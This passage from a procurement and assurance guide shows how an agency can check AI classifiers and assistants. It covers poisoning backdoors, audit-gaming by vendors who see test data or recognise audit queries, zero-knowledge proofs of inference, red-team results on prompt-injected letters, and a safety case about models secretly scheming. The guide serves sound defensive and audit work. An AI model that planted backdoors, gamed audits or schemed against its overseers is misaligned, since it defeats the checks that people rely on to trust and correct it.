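| 1,001 | about 200 | 500 |

Withstanding 500 poisoned documents, the number in Clarke and colleagues' digit experiment, would leave each model with about 200 documents to train on. A vendor can measure the loss of accuracy without staging an attack, by comparing the share of forgeries that the models catch by voting with the share that a single model trained on all the documents catches. With 201 models, the agency would also need 402,000 model runs a day, about a tenth of what randomised smoothing would take.

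The guarantee may understate the real protection. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners? (2023)* notes that the calculation considers the worst attack on each test document separately, whereas an attacker who wants to cause errors on all of them must use a single poisoned dataset. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation (2022)* closes part of that gap. A ring that only wants its own forgeries accepted is closer to the worst case, so the agency should keep the cautious figure.

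The guarantee also covers only the documents that the vendor divided into groups, not bought-in components. If all 201 models start from the same pretrained network, a backdoor in that network could affect every vote.

### Applying the checks to the agency's classifier

The component list for the classifier could have four entries:

| Component | Who could have tampered with it | Evidence to request |
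|---|---|---|
| Image network trained on public photographs | Its developer, or anyone who posted photographs where the developer collected them | Developer, version, download date and hash; scan results with a positive control |
| The 200,000 applicants' records | Applicants, and the staff who labelled the documents | Collection dates, who labelled each document, and a second opinion on a random sample |
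| Documents accepted since launch | Applicants, including the fraud ring | Date and batch of each document; tests of the model trained on the full mixture |
| Software that crops and compresses images | Its maintainers | Version and hash; repeat tests after each update |

The third entry is the hardest to defend. The ring submits real identity cards, so a second reviewer would confirm every label, and the issuing authority would confirm that the cards are genuine. But Clarke and colleagues note that when poisoned images have correct labels, a model can learn them from their ordinary features and ignore the trigger.

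The agency can look for the trigger in its own files. Before each retraining, staff or software would list the marks that recur on cards from unrelated applicants, such as stamps, stickers or pen strokes. After retraining, testers would paste each mark onto 100 known forgeries. A classifier that catches 97% of forgeries and has no backdoor should accept about three. With a backdoor as strong as the one in the digit experiment, it would accept about 60. This test misses marks too faint to list, so the agency should also run each new version alongside the old one and have staff examine the documents that the two versions classify differently.

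The agency could also stop retraining on accepted documents, which would close this route completely, but the classifier would then fall behind as countries issue new passports and forgers change their methods. As a compromise, the vendor could add documents only when a new design appears, and take the examples from the issuing authority instead of applicants.

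## Checking that the evidence is true of the delivered model

The tests described so far cover only the classifier that the vendor brings to them. The agency doesn't learn whether the same classifier will later check applicants' passports, or whether the vendor prepared it specifically for the test documents. If the vendor runs the classifier on its own servers, the agency sees only the answers and could easily miss a switch to a different classifier.

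Companies sometimes prepare for inspectors. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Japanese regulators who were looking for scams in Meta's Ad Library, a tool for searching the company's advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators searched for, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the advertisements that came up in Japan. Meta thereby avoided both a crackdown and the cost of screening advertisements systematically.

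Switching models can also save money. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a company that sells access to a language model could do this by routing requests to a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights less precisely, or ignoring the earlier part of a long conversation.

### Sealing a model without showing it

A *commitment* is a cryptographic seal that fixes a model without revealing it. A simple one works like this:

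1. The vendor adds a long random string to the model file, computes the hash of the two together, and sends the hash to the agency.
2. The vendor keeps the file and the string secret.
3. If the vendor later has to open the commitment, it gives both to an auditor, who recomputes the hash and compares.

The commitment is binding, because nobody can feasibly find a different file and string with the same hash. It is also hiding, because the random string keeps the hash from revealing anything useful about the file. Without the string, a competitor who suspected that the vendor was using a particular public model could hash that model and compare the two hashes.

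### Proving a result about a sealed model

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the vendor can show that a statement about the sealed model is true and reveal nothing else. Suppose the statement is that the committed classifier made 30 mistakes on 1,000 particular forgeries. Real systems are more elaborate, but the central idea is as follows:

1. The vendor runs the classifier on the forgeries and records every step of the arithmetic.
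2. It commits to this record, as it did to the model.
3. Each line of the record has an error, the difference between the recorded result and the correct one. The errors e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on should all be zero. The auditor picks a random number r, and the vendor has to show that e₁ + r·e₂ + r²·e₃ + … = 0.
4. The vendor shows this from the committed record, with random numbers masking the values themselves.

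If a record of n lines contains any error, at most n − 1 values of r make the sum zero. With a trillion lines and about 2^124 possible values of r, the chance that a false record passes for a random r is below 1 in 10^25. The auditor can therefore check the whole record with one equation.

This works only if the vendor commits before it knows r. If it knew that r would be 5, it could put errors of −5 and 1 on the first two lines, and they would cancel. Software often computes r from the commitment, so the vendor can't know r before committing and nobody has to exchange messages.

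### A certified model that fails on new data

The same mistake in ordering can ruin the whole audit. In many published schemes, the auditor can hand over the test data first or use a public dataset. The provider then commits to a model and proves its accuracy on that data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) shows that a provider who sees the test data before committing can choose training data that makes the certificate worthless. In one of the paper's attacks, a model had a certified accuracy above 99% on the audit data but was less than 30% accurate on fresh data from the same population.

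The cryptography correctly proved that the provider trained the committed model on the committed data and that this model gave the certified answers. But the proof covered only the audit data, and the auditor wanted to know how the model treated everyone else. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer that saves money by denying claims. It could pass an accuracy audit with a model that rejects nearly every real customer.

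The experiments covered six standard datasets, such as records of income and credit, mostly with 1,000 audit records. The attack worked even when the provider knew only part of the audit data. It also worked against fairness audits, where a model showed almost no difference between men and women on the audit data and an almost total difference on new data. Standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data regularly failed to find anything suspicious. Most experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than the agency's classifier, and the results for neural networks are preliminary. But the repair is simple, so the agency has no reason to rely on its vendor's model being harder to manipulate.

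Luck and colleagues also reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six had no protection. The other three didn't specify when the provider sees the audit data, but their designers suggested using public datasets, which would make the schemes vulnerable. The remaining three of the nine resisted the attack, but their proofs covered only the audit data or the queries that customers had already sent.

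One of the vulnerable schemes certifies differential privacy by proving that the vendor followed the private training procedure. The proof doesn't show that each person appears only once in the data, so the privacy unit problem arises again, and here the vendor may cause it deliberately. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record with a separate key, but leave designing such a system to future work.

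### Making the vendor commit first

The test data needs to be independent of both the model and its training data. To ensure this, the provider first commits to the model, the auditor then draws a fresh sample, and the provider proves its result on that sample. Luck and colleagues prove that a pass then supports a conclusion about the whole population, with a small chance of error.

For accuracy, suppose the target error rate is t and the auditor passes any model whose error on n fresh samples is at most t + δ. A model that meets the target will almost always pass, and one whose true error is above t + 2δ will almost always fail. The chance of a wrong decision in either case is at most

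2 × e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 samples and a δ of 2 percentage points, this is below 0.1%. For a δ of 1 point, the auditor needs 40,000 samples.

The agency can keep its own rule, which allows 38 mistakes on 1,000 forgeries, because the proof of the repair works with any rule whose two error rates are known. Under that rule, a classifier that misses 5% of forgeries can pass up to 5% of the time, a larger risk than 0.1%, but the agency needs only a tenth as many documents. The full sequence would be:

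1. The agency publishes the claim, the number of test documents and the pass mark, but none of the documents.
2. The vendor finishes the classifier and commits to the weights, the software that crops the scans, and the score above which the system calls a document forged.
3. The agency draws 1,000 forgeries at random from a collection the vendor has never seen, and does the same for genuine documents.
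4. The vendor runs the committed system on them and proves how many mistakes it made.
5. If the system passes, the agency signs the commitment.
6. Once the system is in use, the vendor proves that the committed system produced each answer, or each answer in a random sample, from the scan the agency sent.

The agency can't take the test documents from the 200,000 records it gave the vendor for training. It also can't rely on the forgeries that the current classifier has caught, because those are easy for such a classifier to detect. It could commission new forgeries from a laboratory, or have staff examine a random sample of incoming documents by hand.

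The agency also has to count commitments, because a vendor can easily make many. A vendor with a classifier that misses 5% of forgeries could commit to ten slightly different versions and take the test ten times, and its chance of passing at least once would be as high as 40%. The agency should allow one attempt, or set a stricter pass mark for each retry. It also needs new documents for every attempt and every retrained version, because the vendor may have learned from the old ones.

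The vendor should also commit to the assistant's language model, its standing instructions, any filters and the permission table before the red team starts. If the vendor changes one of them during the test, the results from before the change are for a different system.

### Auditors who hide their questions

Many auditors can only send questions to a live service and record the answers. If the provider recognises the questions, it can alter the answers without changing the model. Godinot and colleagues calculate how few answers the provider must alter to hide a difference in a fairness audit, which compares how often a model gives a favourable answer to two groups. With 400 questions split equally between the groups, the provider can hide a difference of one percentage point by altering two answers.

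One proposal is to hide from the provider which questions count. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate questions, and the provider answers all of them and commits to the table of answers. The auditor then looks up a random subset using *private information retrieval*, in which the provider's server works on an encrypted request and returns an encrypted answer, so the provider never learns which row the auditor read. For a 128 KiB table, which could hold about a million yes-or-no answers, the online part of each lookup took only about a millisecond.

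To catch changes, the auditor includes some questions to which it already knows the live service's answers. If the provider changes m of n answers, the auditor has k such questions, and the provider fails to recognise each of them with probability q, the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

With two changed answers in 400, 50 check questions and q at 0.8, the chance of detection is only 18%. In the hidden audit, the provider must change answers across the whole candidate set, so m is a larger share of the answers. Godinot and colleagues report that the chance of detection often roughly doubled in their examples, though it stayed very small for a dataset where one group made up only 8% of records.

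The doubling is probably too favourable to their method. It compares the smallest number of changes that could work in an ordinary audit with a number that would be enough in the hidden one, where a provider might manage with fewer. The researchers calculated the detection rates from these numbers and did not test them against someone trying to cheat. Hidden questions also can't stop a provider from answering every question in the candidate set with a better model than the one its customers get, unless the check questions expose the substitution.

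The agency has an easier option, because it controls the stream of documents. It can mix 50 new test forgeries a day into the 2,000 real applications and have its 1,000 results after 20 days. If the test files look like the others, the vendor can't treat them differently. This tests the live service directly, but the vendor could still switch models afterwards.

### Certifying a model without seeing its training data

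A vendor may also refuse to show its training data. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, look for signs of poor training that an outsider can check through a zero-knowledge proof. Sharpness is how much a small change to the weights raises a model's error on its training data. Models with low sharpness tend to do better on new data. Earlier measures apply one change and measure the average effect. Their method applies a series of small changes, each based on a random batch of training examples, and records the sharpness after each one. If the model is unstable, the sharpness jumps as the changes accumulate.

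In experiments, this measure flagged overfitted models, which have learned their training examples too closely, and models with planted backdoors, even when test accuracy had not revealed the problem. For the image classifier VGG-11, the proof took 88.87 minutes. Proving every step of its training would take an estimated 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years.

The proof assumes that the committed training data is authentic, so it doesn't protect against the provider in Luck and colleagues' attack, who chooses that data to deceive the auditor. The agency's fraud ring is different because the vendor doesn't know it holds the poisoned applications. The agency could ask for the measure after each retraining and investigate any unusual value, but a normal value wouldn't show that the classifier has no backdoor.

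### What proofs cost in late 2026

Proofs about individual answers have become much faster, but they still take far more computing than the answers themselves. For smaller models, *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives figures for image classifiers, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives figures for GPT-2 on ordinary processors. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the output of a 32-billion-weight language model on one graphics processor. FlashProve, which Anthropic published on 2 November 2026 in *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, handles the largest model so far. Help Net Security reports its measurements in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

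| Model | Amount proved | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier, 15 million weights | One image | 88.3 seconds | *Toward Web 4.0* |
| VGG-16, newer software | One image | 2.2 seconds | *Toward Web 4.0* |
| GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | Solberg |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 17 billion active per token | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average | Help Net Security |

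Proving the classifier's answers on the 1,000 test forgeries would take longer than the 37 minutes implied by the 2.2-second figure. A VGG-16 with 15 million weights is the version for images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the agency's scans have 49 times as many pixels. If the newer software was also timed on small images, and if proving time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, the test would take about 30 hours. Proving each day's 2,000 answers would take about 60 hours of computing, or three machines running almost continuously.

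For the assistant, Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens. If every letter used that many, proofs for all 25,000 would cost $1,600 a day. The agency could instead wait until the vendor has delivered the day's answers and then request proofs for 100 letters chosen at random, which would cost $6.40. If the vendor had used a cheaper model on 5% of that day's letters, the agency would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of catching it.

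Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights, so a vendor with a secret model couldn't use them indefinitely. A proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 MiB. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are 18.78 MB and take 17 seconds to check. The vendor first spends 39 minutes committing to the model, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

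FlashProve's other limits would rule it out for many letters. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), it handles at most 1,024 tokens, works only with models that use just part of their network for each token, and doesn't support random sampling of words. It also doesn't hide the model's architecture, and the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. Solberg adds that a proof checks a single token by default, and that a reply someone had cut short would still verify as a shorter reply.

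Both systems prove a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while most services use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the software and the number of requests processed together. Song objects that an honest provider running the ordinary version will sometimes be unable to produce a proof, because the two versions gave different answers. Solberg responds by serving the whole-number version to customers as well. In one test, it generated text at 79% of the speed of a common compressed version when handling 32 requests at once. Its most likely next token matched the original model's in 86.3% of positions. If the vendor takes this route, the agency has to run its security tests on the whole-number version, because that version will process applicants' letters.

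Song's own design leaves the service unchanged and checks random parts of the calculation, allowing for rounding. Under its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples. The largest full demonstration of the newest version that Song timed used a model with 0.6 billion weights and took about 450 seconds.

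The big suppliers don't yet offer any of this as a routine service. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) reported that none of the four vendors it examined offered zero-knowledge proofs of answers, and it rated the technique as needing further research and development.

### Hashes, site visits and secure hardware

If the agency runs the classifier on its own servers, it needs no cryptographic proof. It can hash the weights, the cropping software and the settings at the test and again each time the system starts, and compare the hashes. The check takes seconds. It doesn't work for a service on the vendor's servers, because the vendor could send the hash of one file and run another.

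A vendor that won't hand over its model may let an auditor test it on the vendor's premises. The auditor recomputes the commitment from the file, loads the file onto a machine without a network connection, and runs the fresh test documents. This gives the same result as the zero-knowledge proof of accuracy, but the auditor has to visit, control the machine, and keep the documents secret until the vendor has committed. To check the live service later, the auditor can run new documents through both the service and the tested file. Small differences in confidence scores may come from rounding, but a different model would usually produce larger ones.

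*Secure hardware* can let the agency check, without repeated visits, that the live service runs the software it tested. As the software loads, a chip hashes each part and signs the hashes with a key built in by the manufacturer. The agency compares the signed hashes with those from the test. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes one arrangement in which a separate server releases the keys to the model only if the hashes match. The model runs its normal calculations, so the vendor avoids the large overhead of a proof.

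The agency then has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and consider who has physical access to the machine. As noze notes, NVIDIA excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from what its H100 protection covers. A vendor that runs the chips in its own building is well placed to attempt one, whereas a vendor that rents them from a large cloud company would need that company's help. For an agency worried about a supplier cutting costs, this protection may be enough. The signed hashes show only which software is running, so the agency still needs the fresh test to know whether the software is any good.

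Sampling can also make cryptographic checks faster. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and then reveals only those on a path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check about 12, whereas an earlier system needed 388 seconds to prove the whole calculation of a 7-billion-weight model. The check is weaker, though, because the auditor sees only a small part of the calculation. The provider also has to reveal some of its weights.

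Usage logs are the most widely available record, but the vendor writes them. If the vendor is under suspicion, a log needs support from one of the other checks.

### What open weights and code can replace

If a vendor publishes its model's weights or gives them to the agency, most of the reasons for zero-knowledge proofs disappear. The agency can download the weights, hash them and run any test it likes. Luck and colleagues point out that proofs about open models can also require less computation, since the weights don't have to be kept secret.

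The attack on certified accuracy works just as well on an open model. A 99% score on a public benchmark means little if the developer had the benchmark during training, even though anyone can reproduce the score. The agency would still need test documents that were created after the vendor finished the model, or that nobody outside the agency had seen by then.

Published weights also don't show which model a hosted service is running. The agency could repeat some of the service's calculations, but even the correct model's answers would sometimes differ because of rounding. *TOPLOC* allows for this by having the service store a fingerprint of the model's internal values, 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens. Someone with the weights can then recompute the values and check that they match within a tolerance. In the published tests, this detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised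 no false alarms, and checking was significantly faster than producing the original answer. The checker needs the full prompt as well as the weights, so the method would suit the agency's own auditors better than the public.

Publishing the training code helps an expert find a hidden trigger or errors in the privacy accounting, but it doesn't prove that this code produced the delivered weights. Repeating the training usually gives slightly different weights, and private training adds fresh random noise each time. To tie the weights to the code and data without trusting the vendor, the agency would need a witness to the training or a cryptographic proof of it, such as the one Bell and colleagues designed for private training.

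Publishing the weights would also make the classifier easier to attack. The agency's threat model assumes that forgers don't have the weights, and having them would make adversarial speckle much easier to compute. Anyone could also run membership inference attacks with no limit on queries. The agency should therefore ask for the weights under a confidentiality agreement and run the classifier on its own servers, where a file hash is enough to check that it is the model the evidence describes. This may not be possible for the assistant if a third company owns the language model and won't release it. The agency can then ask for the assistant to run on secure hardware in a data centre that neither the vendor nor the model's owner controls, and keep sending test letters through the live service.

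## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

The agency now has test results, audit reports and a privacy claim, and it has checked that they describe the models it is buying. Some results are good, some are poor, and the agency has no evidence about a few harms. Someone has to decide whether this is enough to deploy the models.

### Six steps

1. Rank the harms. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, judge how critical a harm is by its severity, people's exposure to it, and whether anyone can step in to control it. The more critical the harm, the stronger the evidence the agency should insist on.
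2. Match each harm to a claim, and each claim to the strongest evidence available. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, separate controls, such as audit trails and sign-offs, from tests of how a system behaves. Controls establish who is responsible, but only a test or a proof can support a claim about a failure rate.
3. List the gaps, including every assumption that nobody has tested.
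4. Add limits on use that reduce the harm a gap could cause.
5. Name the person who accepts the residual risk, which is the risk left after all these measures.
6. Approve, approve with conditions, or refuse. An approval should name the version it covers and the date it expires.

US federal agencies have a formal version of the fifth step. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires someone who took no part in developing a high-impact AI system to review its impact assessment. The official who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs. OMB presumes that AI used to decide benefit claims or detect benefit fraud is high-impact.

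Sign-off means little without documented evidence to support it. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026), an inspector general examined five high-impact AI uses at the US tax agency. Two had no documented impact assessment, and four had no records of data-quality testing. The signatory also needs the authority to switch the system off, which rules out a project manager whose deadline depends on approval.

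### The classifier

Suppose the vendor sealed its classifier before the agency drew the test documents. If the agency wants 95% confidence that the error rate on genuine documents is at most 1%, it can accept no more than four mistakes in 1,000.

| Harm, most serious first | Claim | Evidence | Gap | Limit on use | Who accepts the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest applicant is flagged and left without money | Below 1% of genuine documents | 3 of 1,000 flagged | The sample probably contained no refugee travel documents | Staff check flagged documents within a day, and check all documents of rare types | Head of payments |
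| A forgery passes | Below 5% within three attempts | 30 of 1,000 passed; the rule allows 38 | State-sponsored forgers; a backdoor in the bought-in image network | Staff recheck 50 randomly chosen accepted documents a day | Head of fraud prevention |
| Someone learns that a person applied | Epsilon of at most 1 for all versions | Epsilon of 8 for one version; a membership test using only the classifier's answers found 0.2% of applicants at 0.1% false alarms | The claim fails | The agency runs the classifier itself, hides its scores, and bars retraining on applicants' documents | Head of the agency |

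The daily recheck mainly serves as an alarm for a sudden rise in missed forgeries. At the tested rate, 0.6 forgeries a day get through, and 50 daily rechecks would find one about every three months. If forgers discovered a reliable trick and all 20 got through, staff would find one every other day, provided they can recognise a forgery when they look closely.

The agency should leave the privacy claim marked as failed. It set the limit of 1 before the bids arrived, and raising it to 8 now would fit the threshold to the product. The agency can't rely on official guidance to decide whether 8 is tolerable. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that OMB's guidance fully addressed only two of ten privacy challenges that experts identified, and that it was unclear about how to audit systems that process sensitive data.

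The agency can still ask whether the limits on use make the failure acceptable. Using only the classifier's answers, the blackmailer with 10,000 identity cards would correctly identify about two applicants and wrongly accuse nine other people. That result covers one attack and would not hold if someone stole the weights, so the head of the agency signs a statement accepting that specific risk. OMB similarly lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year.

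The decision is to approve this version for one year, subject to the limits in the table. The ban on retraining also prevents the fraud ring from getting its data into the training set.

### Writing the argument down

Each claim about the classifier rests mostly on one test, but the claim that the assistant is secure depends on several results combined, so the agency has to write down how they fit together. Safety engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power do this in an *assurance case*, which *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. Safety cases and security cases are both types of assurance case.

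An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test report. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers break a large claim into smaller ones until evidence directly supports each one.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* applies this to a government pilot in which a language model replaced one of the two people who score each tender. Nobody knows the correct score for a tender, so the claim was that the new arrangement is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic tenders, pairs of people were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and a person paired with the model 2.8% of the time. The accepted limit was 5%.

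The written case makes its weak points easy to find. On 200 tenders, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender. If the rate counts whole tenders, even five inconsistent ones would leave the 95% upper limit slightly above 5%. The definition of risk includes security and privacy, but the evidence covers only agreement, fairness and the quality of the written justifications. Nobody tested whether a supplier could manipulate the model by hiding an instruction in its tender.

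More evidence doesn't always help. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling results that could fail for the same reason. If the red team and the sampling test both used typed letters, neither would reveal a weakness in how the scanner reads handwriting.

### A claim with no evidence behind it

The case for the assistant might look like this:

- Claim: fewer than 1 in 1,000 attack letters put a false income or address into a case file.
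- Argument: the checking software never makes such a change without a caseworker's approval, so the failure rate is the share of attack letters that reach the approval screen multiplied by the share of those that caseworkers approve.
- Smaller claim: the software enforces the permission table. Evidence: testers assumed a fully deceived model and tried all 56 combinations of tool, file and origin.
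- Smaller claim: at most 20% of attack letters reach the screen. Evidence: the red team's log.
- Smaller claim: caseworkers approve fewer than 1 in 200 of those. Evidence: none.

The multiplication is correct, since 20% of 1 in 200 is 1 in 1,000, but nobody has measured the last number. The vendor could offer the approval screen as evidence. Buscemi and colleagues list human fallback as a control, which an assessor checks by confirming that the system can hand over to a person. The assistant would pass that check even if its caseworkers approved everything.

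Google DeepMind's published safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model has a similar gap, according to Barrett and colleagues. The case is meant to show that the model can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Part of the argument is that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The company labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat model, worked example or case study.

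The reviewers also offered counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. That meets the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the outage was an accident and so is weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a bad software release, which falls short of the threshold. The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

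The agency can collect the missing evidence itself. To show with 95% confidence that caseworkers approve fewer than 1 in 200 malicious changes, testers would have to send them 598 such changes and have none approved.

### The assistant

| Harm, most serious first | Evidence | Gap | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply reveals another claimant's details | No leak in 2,995 attack letters; the software blocked every forbidden combination | No test used a letter bearing someone else's reference number | Staff send all replies |
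| A false income or address enters a file | 20% of attack letters reached the approval screen | Nobody has measured how often caseworkers approve malicious changes | The assistant cannot change case files |
| A false note misleads a caseworker | None; the testers didn't count notes | The rate is unknown | Labels from a fixed list replace notes |

The same claim, with its limit of 1 in 1,000 attack letters, covers all three harms. The limits on use in the table would remove most of what the agency wanted to buy, so the verdict is to refuse the assistant as tendered.

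Security agencies give similar advice. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK recommend expanding an AI agent's access in phases and using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Work on benefit files falls outside that limit because the files are highly sensitive. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that prompt injection will remain a residual risk, and that a system that can't tolerate this risk may not be a good use of a language model. He also advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

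The agency could still run a three-month trial of a reduced version, with the head of payments signing for it. The assistant would attach labels from the fixed list, much as DWP's tools do, and staff would handle every letter as before. Caseworkers would also practise approving changes on a copy of the files, and testers would mix in ten malicious requests a day. Sixty working days would give 600 requests, enough to test the missing claim. The trial would probably overstate how well caseworkers catch attacks, because people who see ten a day are likely to be more alert than people who see one a month.

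Organizations can also realistically refuse to keep using a system they have already deployed. The US Department of Veterans Affairs withdrew or retired four AI uses when OMB's deadline for managing high-impact AI passed in April 2026, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

### Whether to wait for guarantees

Some researchers would want more than this before any high-stakes use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, calls for quantitative guarantees, ideally proofs that a system meets a safety specification within a model of the world, or at least proofs of an upper limit on its chance of failing. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) lists formal verification before use among the published criteria for critical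 applications. The best argument for this view is that attackers look for the cases that testers missed. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on other safety-critical industries, agree that tests of a black-box model can't justify a highly critical deployment on their own.

Cullen and colleagues are the main critics of relying on certificates, which they say cover too little and make buyers complacent. They also say that certification software is far from ready for production, and that papers rarely give buyers enough detail to compare how much computing each method needs. They want better certificates, with clearer statements of what each one covers, and don't propose trials as a substitute.

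OMB argues against delay and tells agencies to remove unnecessary requirements. It exempts small, short pilots from its minimum safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies them and, where possible, people can opt in or out. It also requires agencies to compare the expected benefits of high-impact AI with those of their existing processes.

That comparison is the strongest argument for going ahead, because the existing process has no guarantee either. Suppose caseworkers miss 10% of forgeries, or two a day, while the classifier misses 0.6 a day. Waiting a year for a proof would let through about 350 extra forgeries over 250 working days. The agency would need to measure the caseworkers' miss rate, for example by giving them the same 1,000 forgeries.

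But average error rates don't show whether one failure makes others more likely. Barrett and colleagues point out that AI systems work faster than people and are more likely to repeat the same mistake. A forger who gets past one tired caseworker may meet an alert one next time, but a forger who finds a way to fool the classifier can reuse it. A fair comparison would therefore use the classifier's error rate under adaptive attack.

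The two sides are easier to reconcile once the agency asks whether it could undo a single failure. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) limits its argument to low-stakes settings, where it takes many bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome. Monitoring works well in those settings because staff can see early failures and stop the system before the harm adds up. Accepting a forged passport is a failure of this kind, but revealing the address of someone hiding from a violent partner is not, because monitoring can't make the address secret again.

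For irreversible harms like that one, the agency should demand a guarantee, and it can often get one because ordinary software controls which files the assistant opens. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that formal verification can't remove every risk, but predicts that it will secure many components and become cheaper as AI coding agents improve. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that proofs are hard to produce even for fairly simple programs, but the agency's permission table is small enough for testers to try every combination of tool, file and origin.

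### What the evidence costs

Meeting the conditions on the classifier would take about one caseworker's time. At five minutes each, checking roughly 25 flagged documents and 50 random ones would take staff a little over six hours a day. Certified training would probably make the classifier miss more ordinary forgeries.

The main drawback of restricting the assistant is that it becomes less useful. David C recommends that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges, but admitted, according to The Record, that this would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". An applicant has no right to edit case files, so the assistant could not edit them while reading her letter. Blocking actions also creates delays and queues. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), a study of rules for approving agents' actions, lists these problems but did not measure them in real use, so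 the agency should measure them during its trial.

Independent review also takes a lot of work. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months to review one safety case, partly because they had to reconstruct information that Google DeepMind had not published. The US tax agency had 225 AI uses in December 2025, and reviewing all of them at that rate would take 75 person-years. Organisations therefore have to save such reviews for the most serious potential harms.

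Small adopters have the hardest time, because the number of tests they need depends on the failure rate they want to show, not on their size. A town office that checks 20 documents a day, 1% of them forged, needs the same 1,000 forgeries as the agency and would take 20 years to see that many. OMB tells federal agencies to share models, data and performance assessments. A town office could reasonably rely on the agency's test if it used the same classifier version, document types and scanning equipment.

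That wouldn't work for the assistant, because its safety depends on local permissions and on the people approving its actions. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a way of recording evidence about AI agents in which no evidence carries over from one deployment to another. A small office that can't run its own tests should let an assistant only label letters.

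## Writing the demand into a contract

The agency's approval of the classifier does not bind the vendor. Unless the contract forbids it, the vendor can send a different version next month, keep quiet about a break-in, or sell another customer a classifier trained on applicants' scans. The agency has the most influence over these terms while bidders are still competing. It can borrow some of the wording from a European standard and a new US purchasing clause.

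### A European standard to cite

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, covers an AI system from design to disposal. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted it in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The standard assigns duties to "Developers", here the vendor, and "System Operators", here the agency. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a bidder can truthfully claim to meet the standard while ignoring every recommendation.

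| Provision | Duty | Who | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks | Both | Shall |
| 5.2.5-1 | Test every released system as part of a security assessment | Vendor | Shall |
| 5.2.5-2 | Test the system before deployment, with the vendor's support | Agency | Shall |
| 5.2.3-3 | Re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | Both | Shall |
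| 5.2.4-1.2 | Publish hashes of model components supplied to others | Vendor | Shall |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Use independent security testers | Both | Should |
| 5.2.5-3 | Share test findings with the operator | Vendor | Should |
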